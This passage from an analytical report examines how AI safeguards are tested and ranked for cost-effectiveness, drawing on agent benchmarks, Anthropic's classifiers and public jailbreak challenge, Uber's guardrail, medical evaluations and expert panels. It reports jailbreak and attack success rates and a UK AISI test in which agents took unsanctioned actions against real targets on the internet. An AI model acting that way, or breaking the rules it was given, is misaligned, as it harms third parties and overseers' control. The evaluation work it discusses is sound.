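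| Safeguard | Tasks without a safety violation, OS-Harm | Tasks without a safety violation, WASP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 54.8% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 77.4% |
| Detailed rules | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 97.6% |

The general prompt comes second on OS-Harm and last of the four on WASP. It leads HarmonyGuard by only 2 tasks in 100 on OS-Harm, which could easily be chance, but trails it by 13 tasks in 84 on WASP, so it is safer to treat the two as level on OS-Harm and far apart on WASP. (The four parts of HarmonyGuard's WASP score average 90.5%, slightly less than the total in the paper, but this would not change the order.) Since a prompt costs almost nothing to add, a buyer would have little safety reason to pay for HarmonyGuard based on the OS-Harm results, but a good one based on the WASP results. SafePred comes first on both,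 but its designers ran the comparison.

Moving from chat to action can change the ranking of models as well as of safeguards. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked two open-weight models to make bank transfers under a rule that capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum. The only safeguard they tested here was the model's own training to follow such rules. When the models could only write text, Llama 3.1 never broke the rule, and Mistral 7B gave advice that broke it in up to 18% of cases, depending on the type of request.

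With a working transfer tool, Llama broke or tried to break the rule in 63% of plain requests and Mistral in none. Llama also did worse in three of the four harder categories. A bank that chose between them based on the text test would pick Llama, but Mistral would usually be the better choice when the models have tools. The test can't show whether Mistral was more careful or, as a much smaller model, just less likely to use the tool.

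Some safeguards let a system act alone only when it is confident enough, and send every other case to a person. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, asked what share of traffic such a system can handle alone if its owner must first use a limited set of labelled examples to prove that its decisions are accurate enough. They call this share availability. Their main tests were on intent routing, which means identifying what a user wants from their message. They also tested tool calls by an agent, comment moderation, the classification of skin lesions, and recommendations.

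Availability fell in every domain as the required accuracy rose, but at very different rates. The tool-call gate stayed fully available when 70% of its decisions had to be correct but was almost entirely unavailable at 90%, where the moderation gate still handled most of its traffic. Each domain used a different underlying model, so the difference may be due to the model as much as the task.

Priye and colleagues also compared methods of sorting traffic into groups that each need their own proof. In intent routing, their method did better than simply giving each group a similar amount of data in 59 of 60 comparisons, but the average gain ranged from less than 1 to 21 percentage points of traffic, depending on the dataset and model. Against random groupings, the results were mixed even within intent routing. On moderation and tool calls, choosing among random groupings did slightly better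 than their full method when both drew on the same pool of candidates. When groups had to respect the boundaries between kinds of service, a more direct method did better in all 20 comparisons. These are methods for planning a gate rather than competing products, but they show that a practical constraint on how a safeguard may be used can also change which option is best.

### Which outcome to count

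The ranking of safeguards also depends on what the analyst counts as success. In the robot benchmark, attacks got past RoboGuard in 82% of cases and AgentSpec in 80%, but the robot carried out the harmful act in 24% of cases with RoboGuard and 36% with AgentSpec. The researchers attribute the lower rate of harm to RoboGuard's ability to send a plan back for revision.

No safeguard was best on all three of protection, usability and speed. RoboSafe gave by far the best protection: only 7% of attacks got past it, and the robot did harm in 6% of cases. But it also blocked 91% of safe tasks, cut the share of safe tasks the robot completed from 65% to 11%, and made the robot take 4.45 times as long. AgentSpec blocked 3% of safe tasks and hardly slowed the robot, which took 1.03 times as long.

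Wang and colleagues averaged these measures with equal weights, which put Llama Guard's early text check first and RoboSafe last. Equal weights are arbitrary, and the right ones depend on how many instructions are malicious. If 100 in every 100,000 were, replacing Llama Guard's text check with RoboSafe would prevent about 14 more harmful acts and block about 88,000 more safe tasks, or about 6,100 for each harmful act prevented. If half of all instructions were malicious, it would block only about 6 more safe tasks for each harmful act prevented. RoboSafe would therefore be the wrong choice for a home but might be worth using at a site under constant attack.

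A safeguard can score well on safety by stopping the agent from completing tasks. OS-Harm includes 44 tasks in which the danger appears only later, such as storing a password in plain text. With the general safety prompt, Chen and colleagues' agent broke no safety rule in any of them, so a ranking by violations alone would put this prompt joint first. But the agent completed only 1 of the 44 tasks, compared with 10 without a safeguard.

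The bank-transfer study shows that the estimated cost of preventing one violation depends on whether attempted or completed violations are counted. Yu and colleagues ran each request twice, once with software that blocked prohibited transfers and once with software that let them through. On requests that needed some arithmetic first, Llama attempted a violation in 82% of cases when the software blocked prohibited transfers and completed one in 41% when the software allowed them.

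Suppose the blocking software costs $820 per 100 tasks, an invented price. Without it, 41 violations would have gone through, so each violation averted costs $20. A firm that counted all 82 blocked attempts in its log as violations prevented would put the cost at $10 each. These figures suggest that such a firm could overstate the software's benefit by a factor of two. If the aim is a model that does not try to break the rule, the software did not achieve it, since Llama still tried in 82% of cases.

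The figures are uncertain for two reasons. The software caught every prohibited transfer because the researchers built it to, so its perfect record is an assumption. The paper also gives the sample as both 50 cases per condition and 100 cases. If the 100 were 50 blocked runs and 50 permitted ones, with 41 violations in each, Llama would have broken the rule in 82% of the runs in both groups. Completed violations would come to 41 out of 100 only because half the runs allowed them. The paper does not rule this out. The distinction between attempts and completed harm matters either way, but the twofold difference may only reflect how the runs were counted.

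### What a test must establish

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three conditions for inferring behaviour in deployment from a test. The test must include enough cases to detect a difference that matters. Its inputs must represent those in deployment. The result must also hold for items outside the test, so that passing is evidence of robustness and not of having learned the test.

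The first condition is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a model without a safeguard gives a harmful answer to 1% of test prompts, and a developer wants to know whether a safeguard halves this. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of prompts needed for each version:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) ÷ (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 3,679

The value 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A test using AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, would detect it only 22.6% of the time. The required number of prompts rises quickly as harm becomes rarer, reaching about 37,000 for each version at a rate of 0.1%.

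Showing that one system is safe enough takes fewer prompts than comparing two. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 520 prompts and a rate of 1%, this chance is 0.5%, so seeing no harm is strong evidence that the rate is below 1%. With a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 59%, so seeing no harm is only weak evidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Kaur therefore argues against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether, because they are informative about common harms and no affordable test would be large enough to be informative about the rarest ones.

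These numbers assume that the prompts are independent, but prompts often aren't. Many test sets contain several variants of one template, and a model that fails on one variant is likely to fail on the others. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, which raises the required sample from 3,679 prompts to about 7,000. Similarly, a hundred messages from an expert count as one trial if each message builds on the last.

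Proving that a safeguard works for each group of users or tasks separately is even more demanding. Priye and colleagues calculate how many labelled examples a gate's owner needs for an 80% chance of proving that at least 90% of the gate's decisions are correct. If 95% are actually correct, one group requires 179 examples. Fifty groups require 450 each, because more groups mean more chances of a false proof. If only 91% are correct, just above the standard, each of the fifty groups requires 13,407, or about 670,000 in total. A small firm needs as many labels as a large one, so the cost per incident averted is higher where there is less traffic.

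On the second condition, Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale of textual similarity, prompts within a benchmark scored about 0.18 with one another and about 0.06 with the real queries. Some difference is expected, because the real queries came from ordinary use and the benchmarks are meant to test attacks. A fair comparison would need a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

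A shift in inputs can invalidate a result even when the safeguard has not changed. Priye and colleagues raised the share of messages that fitted none of a routing system's categories to 30%, and the accuracy of the system's gate fell to 75%, short of the 90% its owner had set it up to reach. Adjusting for the new mix restored the accuracy, but the gate then handled only 46% of traffic. When the correct answers changed but the messages did not, adjusting for the mix could not help, and the owner needed new labels.

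Evidence on the third condition comes from a larger experiment by Choi and Kwon, which tested the safety training of 12 models. Each model answered multiple-choice dilemmas twice, the second time with an added fact that made a different action the safe one. On 125 dilemmas about scarce resources, every model chose correctly more than 90% of the time in the original version. When the fact was added to the dilemmas a model had got right, it kept its old answer in 14% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B was the worst at finding the new safe action and Llama 3.3 70B tied for second-worst, although these two models had the highest original scores. The original scores were too close together to rank the models reliably, and they did not indicate how much the models would differ once the fact was added.

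Some of these may not be failures. A model that distrusts a sudden claim that the rules no longer apply may be resisting manipulation, since attackers make such claims too. Choi and Kwon concede that training models to accept updates more readily could make them easier to deceive. Before paying for such training, a firm would have to test how often the model rejects genuine updates and how often it accepts false ones.

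### How much the order changes

The strongest evidence that safeguards change rank comes from the different attacks on the household robot. Each classifier faced about 300 instructions per attack, so a gap of more than about 8 percentage points is unlikely to be chance. The share of attacks that got through was 32 points lower for EMBGuard than for Llama Guard against rewording, but 50 points lower for Llama Guard against repeated revision. The reversal between checking requests and checking answers is also based on thousands of cases, although it concerns stability rather than harm. The general safety prompt's lead on OS-Harm is too small to count as evidence. The 24 cases in which a cautious action became harmful show what a safeguard cannot do without certain information, but they can't be used to estimate how often cautious actions become harmful in practice.

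In these tests, the ranking of safeguards changed when the inputs or the type of attack changed, but not when only the model behind the safeguard changed. If this pattern is general, a firm could use a ranking from another firm that uses a different model for the same job, but should run its own test if its inputs, attackers or tasks differ. The evidence that rankings carry over between models is weak, because it comes from one benchmark with two models. Safeguards can also keep the same ranking while their effects change, so the firm would still have to estimate how much harm each one would prevent.

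These tests omit much of what a buyer needs to know. Wang and colleagues added each safeguard to an otherwise unprotected robot, so their results do not show what a second safeguard adds to a first. The attackers did not adapt to the safeguards, and several samples are small. The robot benchmark measures delay, and Chen and colleagues also count the text their safeguards process, but neither study converts these measurements into a cost per task. An analyst ranking RoboSafe and Llama Guard by cost-effectiveness would still need the price of the computing, the value of a completed household task and the damage done by a fire.

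## Costs and results in deployed systems

Controlled tests rarely measure what a safeguard costs, but a developer that runs one on real traffic can see the cost in its computing bill. The best-documented case comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which has published figures for two versions of a safeguard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

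### The same safeguard a year apart

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the earlier version, in which one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the model's answer. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In a test of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, a relative reduction of about 95%.

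This protection added 23.7% to the model's computing cost and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. That increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant.

The system faced more persistent attacks from people than from the synthetic prompts. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack it for a week. The 339 people who got an answer to at least one of eight forbidden questions together spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got answers to all eight, one with a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most or all of the questions. Attacking the demonstration was easier than a real attack because participants learned at once whether an answer was good enough, and because Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

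A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a two-stage design that uses much less compute. A linear probe on the model's activations scores every exchange while the model writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a small language model scores the request and answer together. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to stop the answer. The probe can raise many false alarms without annoying users because it only escalates exchanges to the second stage. In a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or one for every 110 escalated.

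The researchers compared this design with a later build of the 2025 design and with two intermediate designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions and each of those answers was at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
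|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design: separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both language models | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The computing overheads are relative to the 2025 design, not to the model it protects. If that design still added 23.7% to the model's computing, the final design would add about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar figure, roughly 1%, for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, an older and larger model.

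Running two language models in sequence cut the cost from 100 to 27.8, partly because of newer models and a more efficient way of running them. Putting a probe first cut the cost by a further factor of eight, because the first language model had accounted for most of what remained. That model cost about a third as much as the second for the same traffic, but it processed all of the traffic, while the second processed about 10%. For every dollar that the second model would cost on all traffic, the pair cost 33 cents plus 10 cents, so the first model accounted for 77% of the total. A probe costs almost nothing because it reuses calculations that the protected model has already made.

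The evidence that the safeguard became cheaper is much stronger than the evidence that it became harder to defeat. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, so one or none would turn up by chance about 12% of the time. The designs also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds of testing. Expert testers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks against the design that uses two language models, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

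The fall in refusals is also smaller than the 87% Anthropic reports, which compares 0.05% with the original 0.38%. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the 2025 design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third.

Even so, a cost-effectiveness estimate from early 2025 would have been badly wrong by January 2026. Suppose that each year a chat service spends $100 million on computing, handles a billion harmless requests and loses $1 for each one it wrongly refuses. Without either version, it would also have 1,000 serious incidents a year, and either version would prevent 950 of them.

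2025 figures: ($23.7m + $3.8m) ÷ 950 ≈ $28,900 per incident averted

2026 figures: ($1.0m + $0.5m) ÷ 950 ≈ $1,600 per incident averted

A rival measure with a constant cost of $10,000 per incident averted would rank above the classifiers in the first year and far below them in the second. The disputed refusal figure has little effect on this comparison, because using 0.073% for the 2025 design lowers its cost only to about $25,700, still well above $10,000. An analyst could not have predicted the fall in cost by extrapolating a trend, because the first redesign, a single classifier that read both sides of the conversation, raised the cost by half before later redesigns cut it. When developers are still redesigning a safeguard, a ranking table should date each entry, and buyers should ask what the next version is likely to cost.

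### Who could repeat the result

A bank that rents a model through an interface receives only text, so it cannot attach a probe to the model's activations, which stay on the developer's machines. The closest design it could copy is the pair of language models, which used eight times as much computing as the version with a probe, or about 6.6% of the protected model's computing on the 2025 base. To keep the figure that low, the bank would also have to match Anthropic's small internal models and its work on making the classifiers run efficiently.

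The bank may not need to copy the developer's classifiers if they already screen its traffic for weapons requests. But most of a bank's incidents will have nothing to do with weapons. To cover fraud or leaked account details, it would need a different constitution, new training data and new tests, and it could not use Anthropic's 95% figure to predict much about how well the new classifiers would work.

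A firm that downloads a model's weights and runs them itself can build a probe, since it has access to the activations. Frontier Model Forum members note that such firms can combine several detection methods, as the original developers do. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that malicious users can retrain an open-weight model for harmful purposes or delete the code meant to prevent misuse. A developer can fix a hosted model for all users at once, but it cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

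Almost none of the people most likely to cause harm therefore use classifiers, which leaves only the safeguards built into the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which removing harmful examples from the training data protected models against later tampering ten times as effectively as defences added after training, although it may also remove useful abilities.

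If a hosted model's weights were stolen, it would be in the same position as a released model. The report found no publicly confirmed case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but it warns that a thief could strip the safeguards from a developer's most capable models. The value of a hosted classifier therefore depends partly on how well the developer guards the model's weights, and a laboratory with weak security should lower its estimate of that value.

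### A guardrail outside the laboratories

Companies that build products on language models also run their own safeguards. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Uber uses with its customer-facing agents. A language model checks each request before it reaches the agent and each answer before it reaches the customer. It compares the message with a list of things the agent is supposed to do, and outputs only "allow" or "block". For a ride-booking assistant, for example, it would block a request for medical advice, even a harmless one.

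The team built a benchmark around four types of agent, for office work, workplace chat, banking and travel. With a detailed list, the guardrail wrongly approved 4.7% of the messages it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 3.6% of the legitimate ones. With only a general description of each agent, the same model wrongly approved 25.0% and wrongly blocked 3.7%. The detailed list therefore reduced wrong approvals by about four-fifths without increasing wrong blocks.

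Most of the improvement came from catching off-topic requests rather than malicious ones. The benchmark had 500 attacks and 496 off-topic messages. With the general description, the guardrail missed 37 attacks and 212 off-topic messages. With the detailed list, it missed 15 attacks and 32 off-topic messages, so 180 of the 202 additional messages it caught were off topic. A firm that cares only about attacks should therefore count a 59% reduction in misses instead of 81%. A firm that finds off-topic answers embarrassing but harmless should give the off-topic catches little weight when estimating harm averted.

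Pal and colleagues report that, on real traffic, the guardrail allows fewer than 2% of the messages it should block and blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate ones. They give no sample sizes for these rates, and they work for the company that runs the system. When attacks are rare, even a guardrail with rates this low can block about as many legitimate requests as attacks. If 1,000 of every 100,000 requests should be blocked, a guardrail with error rates of exactly 2% and 1% blocks 980 of them, along with 990 legitimate requests.

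The system also rejects prompts that exceed a fixed length, which made up 2.1% of a sample of 23,738 prompts. If most of these come from legitimate customers whose requests then fail, the length limit turns away more legitimate customers than the guardrail does by mistake.

The team measured delay most carefully. Both checks run while the customer waits, so the team required 90% of them to finish within 100 milliseconds. At 5 to 50 requests a second on one chip, the median check took 19 to 25 milliseconds and 90% finished within about 60 milliseconds, excluding network time.

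This limit determined which model Uber could use. Models rented from OpenAI and Anthropic could not meet it consistently because requests had to travel to an outside server, so Uber ran an open-weight model on its own machines. The open-weight model it chose, Qwen3-30B-A3B, let through 15% of the attacks in one test set, while another candidate, Qwen3-VL-30B, let through 7%. But the median check in that comparison took 95 milliseconds with the chosen model and 150 with Qwen3-VL-30B. That difference would not matter for a service that processes insurance claims overnight, so Qwen3-VL-30B would probably be the better choice there, even though it blocks slightly more legitimate requests.

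Uber's figures can't be compared with Anthropic's to decide which safeguard is more cost-effective. Anthropic reports successful attacks per thousand expert attempts and computing overhead as a percentage, while Uber reports the share of test messages wrongly approved and the delay in milliseconds. The harms also differ enormously, since Anthropic's safeguard is meant to prevent weapons instructions and Uber's mostly keeps a ride-booking assistant on topic. If a funder converted both results into harm averted, the ranking would depend almost entirely on how severe the funder estimated each harm to be.

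### Evidence from medicine

Data from particular sectors would help with that conversion, but little exists. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, systematic data on how common and severe AI harms are remain limited for most risks. Evidence is especially sparse on what happens when AI interacts with healthcare, finance and education systems.

*Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* provides one of the largest medical datasets, covering four versions of an AI agent that handles patient education, follow-up calls and administration but does not diagnose. A total of 6,234 licensed US clinicians, nearly all nurses, helped evaluate more than 307,000 calls. The share of calls with correct advice rose from about 80% in the first version to 96.79%, 98.75% and 99.38% in the next three. The rate of advice that could have caused severe harm rose from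 0.06% to 0.10%, then fell to 0.00%.

Hippocratic AI, which makes the agent, says that it hired the clinicians to make test calls, so these were not ordinary patient calls, despite the title. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) appears to describe the same evaluation, with a slightly different count, and places it before deployment. Clinicians looking for faults may ask different questions from patients who are ill or confused.

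The design also makes it hard to say what the clinicians' reviews achieved, because the developer improved the agent between versions and there was no control group with the same new models but no reviews. The improvement is an upper limit on the benefit of reviewing only if nothing else made the calls harder. The final 0.00% could be any rate below 0.005%. Hippocratic AI says earlier versions had already made 1.85 million patient calls, and at that volume a rate just below 0.005% would mean about 90 calls with potentially severe harm.

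*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) used a comparison group to study AI Consult, a tool that warns clinicians about possible mistakes. The study was well designed but recorded few events. AI Consult is meant to prevent human error, not to make an AI system safer, but the study shows how much such warnings depend on the people who receive them. Over ten weeks, staff filed five patient safety reports in the group without the tool and seven in the group with it. If both groups were the same size and equally likely to file reports, chance would produce a split at least this uneven 77% of the time.

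The individual cases are more informative than the totals. In three of the five cases without the tool, its warnings might have prevented the mistake if the clinician had been able to see and follow them. In three of the seven cases with the tool, it gave a warning that would probably have prevented or reduced harm, but the clinician did not see it or did not act on it. Counting every correct warning as a prevented error would therefore overstate the tool's benefit, as it would for any safeguard that flags an AI system's output for a person to check.

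*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed user comments on software that writes up medical consultations at a large US health provider. The comments pointed to errors that matter clinically, but the study does not establish the absolute level of risk. People who comment on a bad note may not be typical of users, and a doctor who misses an error cannot report it. A hospital can use such feedback to learn what kinds of error to look for, but it would have to check a random sample of notes to learn how often they occur.

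### Why testing costs more for small firms

Much of the cost of assurance does not depend on how many people use the product. Anthropic's testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the 2026 classifiers, which would cost $170,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. That is 0.17% of the annual computing bill for a service that spends $100 million a year on computing, but 17% for one that spends $1 million. The published overhead of 1% covers only the computing needed to run the classifiers, so the smaller service would underestimate its costs by a factor of about 18 if it treated that figure as the full cost.

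The medical reviews have the same cost structure. If a clinician paid $50 an hour took five minutes to review each of the 307,000 calls (both figures are invented), the evaluation would cost about $1.3 million, or 69 cents for each of the 1.85 million patient calls. A small clinic network that wanted equally thorough evidence for its own agent and expected to make 20,000 calls would pay $64 a call, which could easily exceed what a nurse would charge to make the call.

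Small firms can avoid most of this by relying on a supplier's tests. Whether the supplier's results hold in their own setting matters more for them than for large laboratories, because they have the least money to check. An industry body could pay for one shared test on the types of case its members have in common, so that each member only has to test what is specific to its own service.

### Incidents as evidence on baseline risk

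The value of these safeguards depends on how much harm would occur without them. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally obtained unusually direct evidence on this. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of the runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of discovery. According to Scientific American, the institute found no evidence of harm.

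Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, had not told the agents to stay off the internet, and had switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. The agents therefore had not escaped from anything. An OpenAI spokesperson objected that the test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use".

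The objection is correct, and the result should not be used as an incident rate for ordinary customers. But baseline risk is the risk without the classifiers, so a firm deciding whether to pay for them needs a test with them off. The 10 runs in 122 give a rate of 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.5% to 14% if the runs were independent. All of them used the same challenge, so the interval does not cover uncertainty about other tasks.

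How much the rate matters to a firm depends on what its agents do. If one run in 10,000 involves a comparable task with open internet access and no classifier, and the other runs carry no such risk, the firm should expect about eight runs with unsanctioned actions per million. A firm whose runs are all of that kind should expect 82,000. A classifier that costs the same per run and works equally well at both firms would cost the first firm 10,000 times as much per incident averted. We can't tell from AISI's figures how well the classifier works, because that would take a second set of runs with it switched on.

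Readers also cannot rank Anthropic and OpenAI from the counts without knowing how many runs each model had. Scientific American reports that the challenge involved seven models and that GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, which leaves nine runs in which Mythos 5 misbehaved. If each model had about 17 runs, Mythos 5 misbehaved in roughly half of them and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6%. If Mythos 5 had 60 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had five, the rates would be 15% and 20%, and the order would reverse. Counting actions instead of runs makes the comparison worse, because an agent that keeps misbehaving in one run can add many actions to the total.

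Breaches that laboratories disclose from their own tests are even harder to compare. For example, one laboratory might run a million agent tests a year, have 20 breaches, and find and disclose all of them. Another might run 50,000 tests and have 10 breaches, but monitor only half its tests and disclose the five it finds. The first would disclose four times as many breaches even though its actual breach rate per test is a tenth of the second's. A funder who ranked them by disclosures would direct money to the wrong one and give both a reason to monitor less.

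The rate of breaches caused by misconfigured tests is how often staff give an agent access it should not have, multiplied by how often an agent with that access misuses it. If one test in 1,000 is misconfigured and agents misuse the access 8.2% of the time, the laboratory can expect 82 breaches per million tests. Halving either rate would halve the breaches, and checking configurations may well be cheaper than retraining a model. Checking configurations would not help a bank whose agents need internet access for their normal work, because the bank grants that access deliberately.

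Better data may come from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, which have committed to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU AI Office. To calculate incident rates from these reports, the office would also need to know how many times each model was run, on what kinds of task, with what access and with which safeguards switched on.

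## Rankings made by expert panels

Many safety measures have no operating data, and nobody can test them in advance. A government cannot, for instance, try out a deterrence policy on a sample of hostile states. Funders choosing among such measures often ask experts to score them. The most detailed recent example is *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Irregular (a company that tests the security of AI systems), the research institute RAND and several other organisations.

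The researchers started with five scoping interviews and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then added ideas at a workshop, which brought the list to 68 once duplicates were gone, and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts rated the effort each project would take, including coordination and organisational difficulty as well as money. Finally, two researchers searched public sources for existing efforts on each project, leaving out student work and anything else too small to make substantial progress. They combined the results in one formula:

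cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The added 1 stands for the new effort a funder might start. Before averaging the importance ratings, the researchers converted them from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the guide the raters used.

They published scores for 20 of the 68 projects. An open hub of security guidance and tools came first, with a cost-effectiveness of 2.29, although its importance score of 8.75 was the lowest of the 20. The highest importance score, 46.89, went to a national deterrence strategy, under which the US government would commit to punishing countries that steal or sabotage AI systems. Its cost-effectiveness was only 0.18. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model's weights and data while the model runs, scored 42.73 for importance and 0.02 for cost-effectiveness.

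### Effort decides the order

Gekker and colleagues did not publish the effort ratings or the counts of existing efforts, but dividing importance by cost-effectiveness recovers the denominator, which is effort multiplied by existing efforts plus one:

Resource hub: 8.75 ÷ 2.29 ≈ 3.8

Deterrence strategy: 46.89 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 260

Confidential computing: 42.73 ÷ 0.02 ≈ 2,100

The last figure is rough because a score of 0.02 could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025 before rounding, which puts the denominator anywhere from about 1,700 to 2,850. Even so, the denominators vary by a factor of several hundred across the 20 projects, while importance varies by a factor of 5.4, so the order depends mainly on the denominator. Nine of the ten most important projects have lower cost-effectiveness scores than all ten less important projects.

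Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers chose the 20 projects. The table includes only projects that ranked near the top for importance or cost-effectiveness, so an unimportant project appears only if the denominator of its cost-effectiveness ratio is small. The other 48 projects might show a weaker pattern.

The denominators also make it very unlikely that the experts rated effort on an ordinary scale of 1 to 5. Even with the maximum rating of 5, confidential computing would need at least 340 existing efforts to produce its score. That many substantial projects on one topic would be surprising in a young field, and hard to reconcile with Gekker and colleagues' statement that the count of existing efforts had the least influence of the three factors. If the count varied less than importance did, the effort ratings for the hub and for confidential computing must have differed roughly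 a hundredfold.

The effort scale was probably stretched as much as the importance scale, so the ranking depends mostly on seven people's judgement of how hard each project is. The paper does not print their effort figures, so a funder who disagrees with them about confidential computing cannot replace their figure with its own.

### A first place that depends on one rating

Remapping ratings of 3, 4 and 5 to 1, 10 and 100 can reverse the ranking of two projects. If ten people all rate a project 4, it averages 4.0 on the original scale and 10 on the new one. If seven people rate another project 3 and three rate it 5, it averages only 3.6 on the original scale but (7 × 1 + 3 × 100) ÷ 10 = 30.7 on the new one. The second project moves ahead because a single 5 now counts as much as ten 4s.

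This also happened with the real ratings. Each published average is a whole number of points divided by the number of raters, which was at most 14. Using this and the published standard deviations, we can work out the individual ratings for some projects. For the hub, only one set of ratings produces both an average of 8.75 and a standard deviation of 27.82.

| Project | Raters giving 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | Average before remapping | Average after remapping | Cost-effectiveness |
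|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence strategy | 4, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 4.00 | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Rules for what AI agents may access | 5, 5, 2, 0, 0 | 4.25 | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 4, 7, 0, 0, 0 | 4.36 | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Resource hub | 1, 1, 5, 4, 1 | 2.75 | 8.75 | 2.29 |

Confidential computing has the highest original average of these four projects, and nobody rated it below 4. After remapping, it falls behind the deterrence strategy, which got a 3 or less from three of its nine raters.

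The hub's position is even more sensitive. Twelve people rated it, and the one who gave it a 5 supplied 100 of its 105 points. If that person had chosen 4, the hub's importance would have been 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness about 0.33, and it would have fallen from first place among the AI security projects to outside the top ten. If the original ratings were used instead of the remapped ones, the hub would rank first among the 20 whether that person chose 4 or 5, because its denominator is only a third of the next smallest.

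Stretching the scale makes sense if the best projects are many times as valuable as good ones, because a 5 on the original scale counts for only a quarter more than a 4. Gaps that large exist, for example among the African HIV programmes. But a stretched scale needs many more raters, because each top rating affects the result so much. The panel could not reliably rank its top ten projects. The gap in importance between the first and the tenth is 11.7 points, which is only about half the standard error of the difference if the two sets of ratings are treated as independent.

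Gekker and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that the remapping may amplify extreme ratings and that small groups make the scores sensitive to individual judgements. They used the original scale to show how much the raters disagreed about importance, because the remapped standard deviations looked too large to interpret.

### Crowded fields, different settings and interested parties

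The formula divides a project's value equally among everybody working on it, so a new effort gets all of the credit if nobody else is working on the problem and a tenth if nine others are. The researchers chose equal shares because they didn't know how much each effort contributes. However, a funder needs to know the marginal value of a new effort, and an equal share gives only the average.

Suppose each effort has the same independent chance, p, of solving a problem, and one success is enough. The chance that a tenth effort succeeds where the first nine failed is p × (1 − p)⁹. For a hard problem with p = 10%, this is 3.9%, so the tenth effort is worth 39% as much as the first. For an easier problem with p = 50%, it is 0.1%, so the tenth effort is worth 0.2% as much as the first. The formula values the tenth effort at 10% of the first in both cases, which undervalues new work on the hard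 problem and overvalues it on the easier one. Some efforts also make others more valuable. For example, a system for sharing reports of security incidents becomes more useful as more laboratories join it.

Errors in the count matter most when the count is low. If the researchers counted no existing resource hubs but missed one, the hub's correct score would be 1.15 instead of 2.29, and it would drop to third. They acknowledge that they may have undercounted because they could not see confidential work inside companies and governments.

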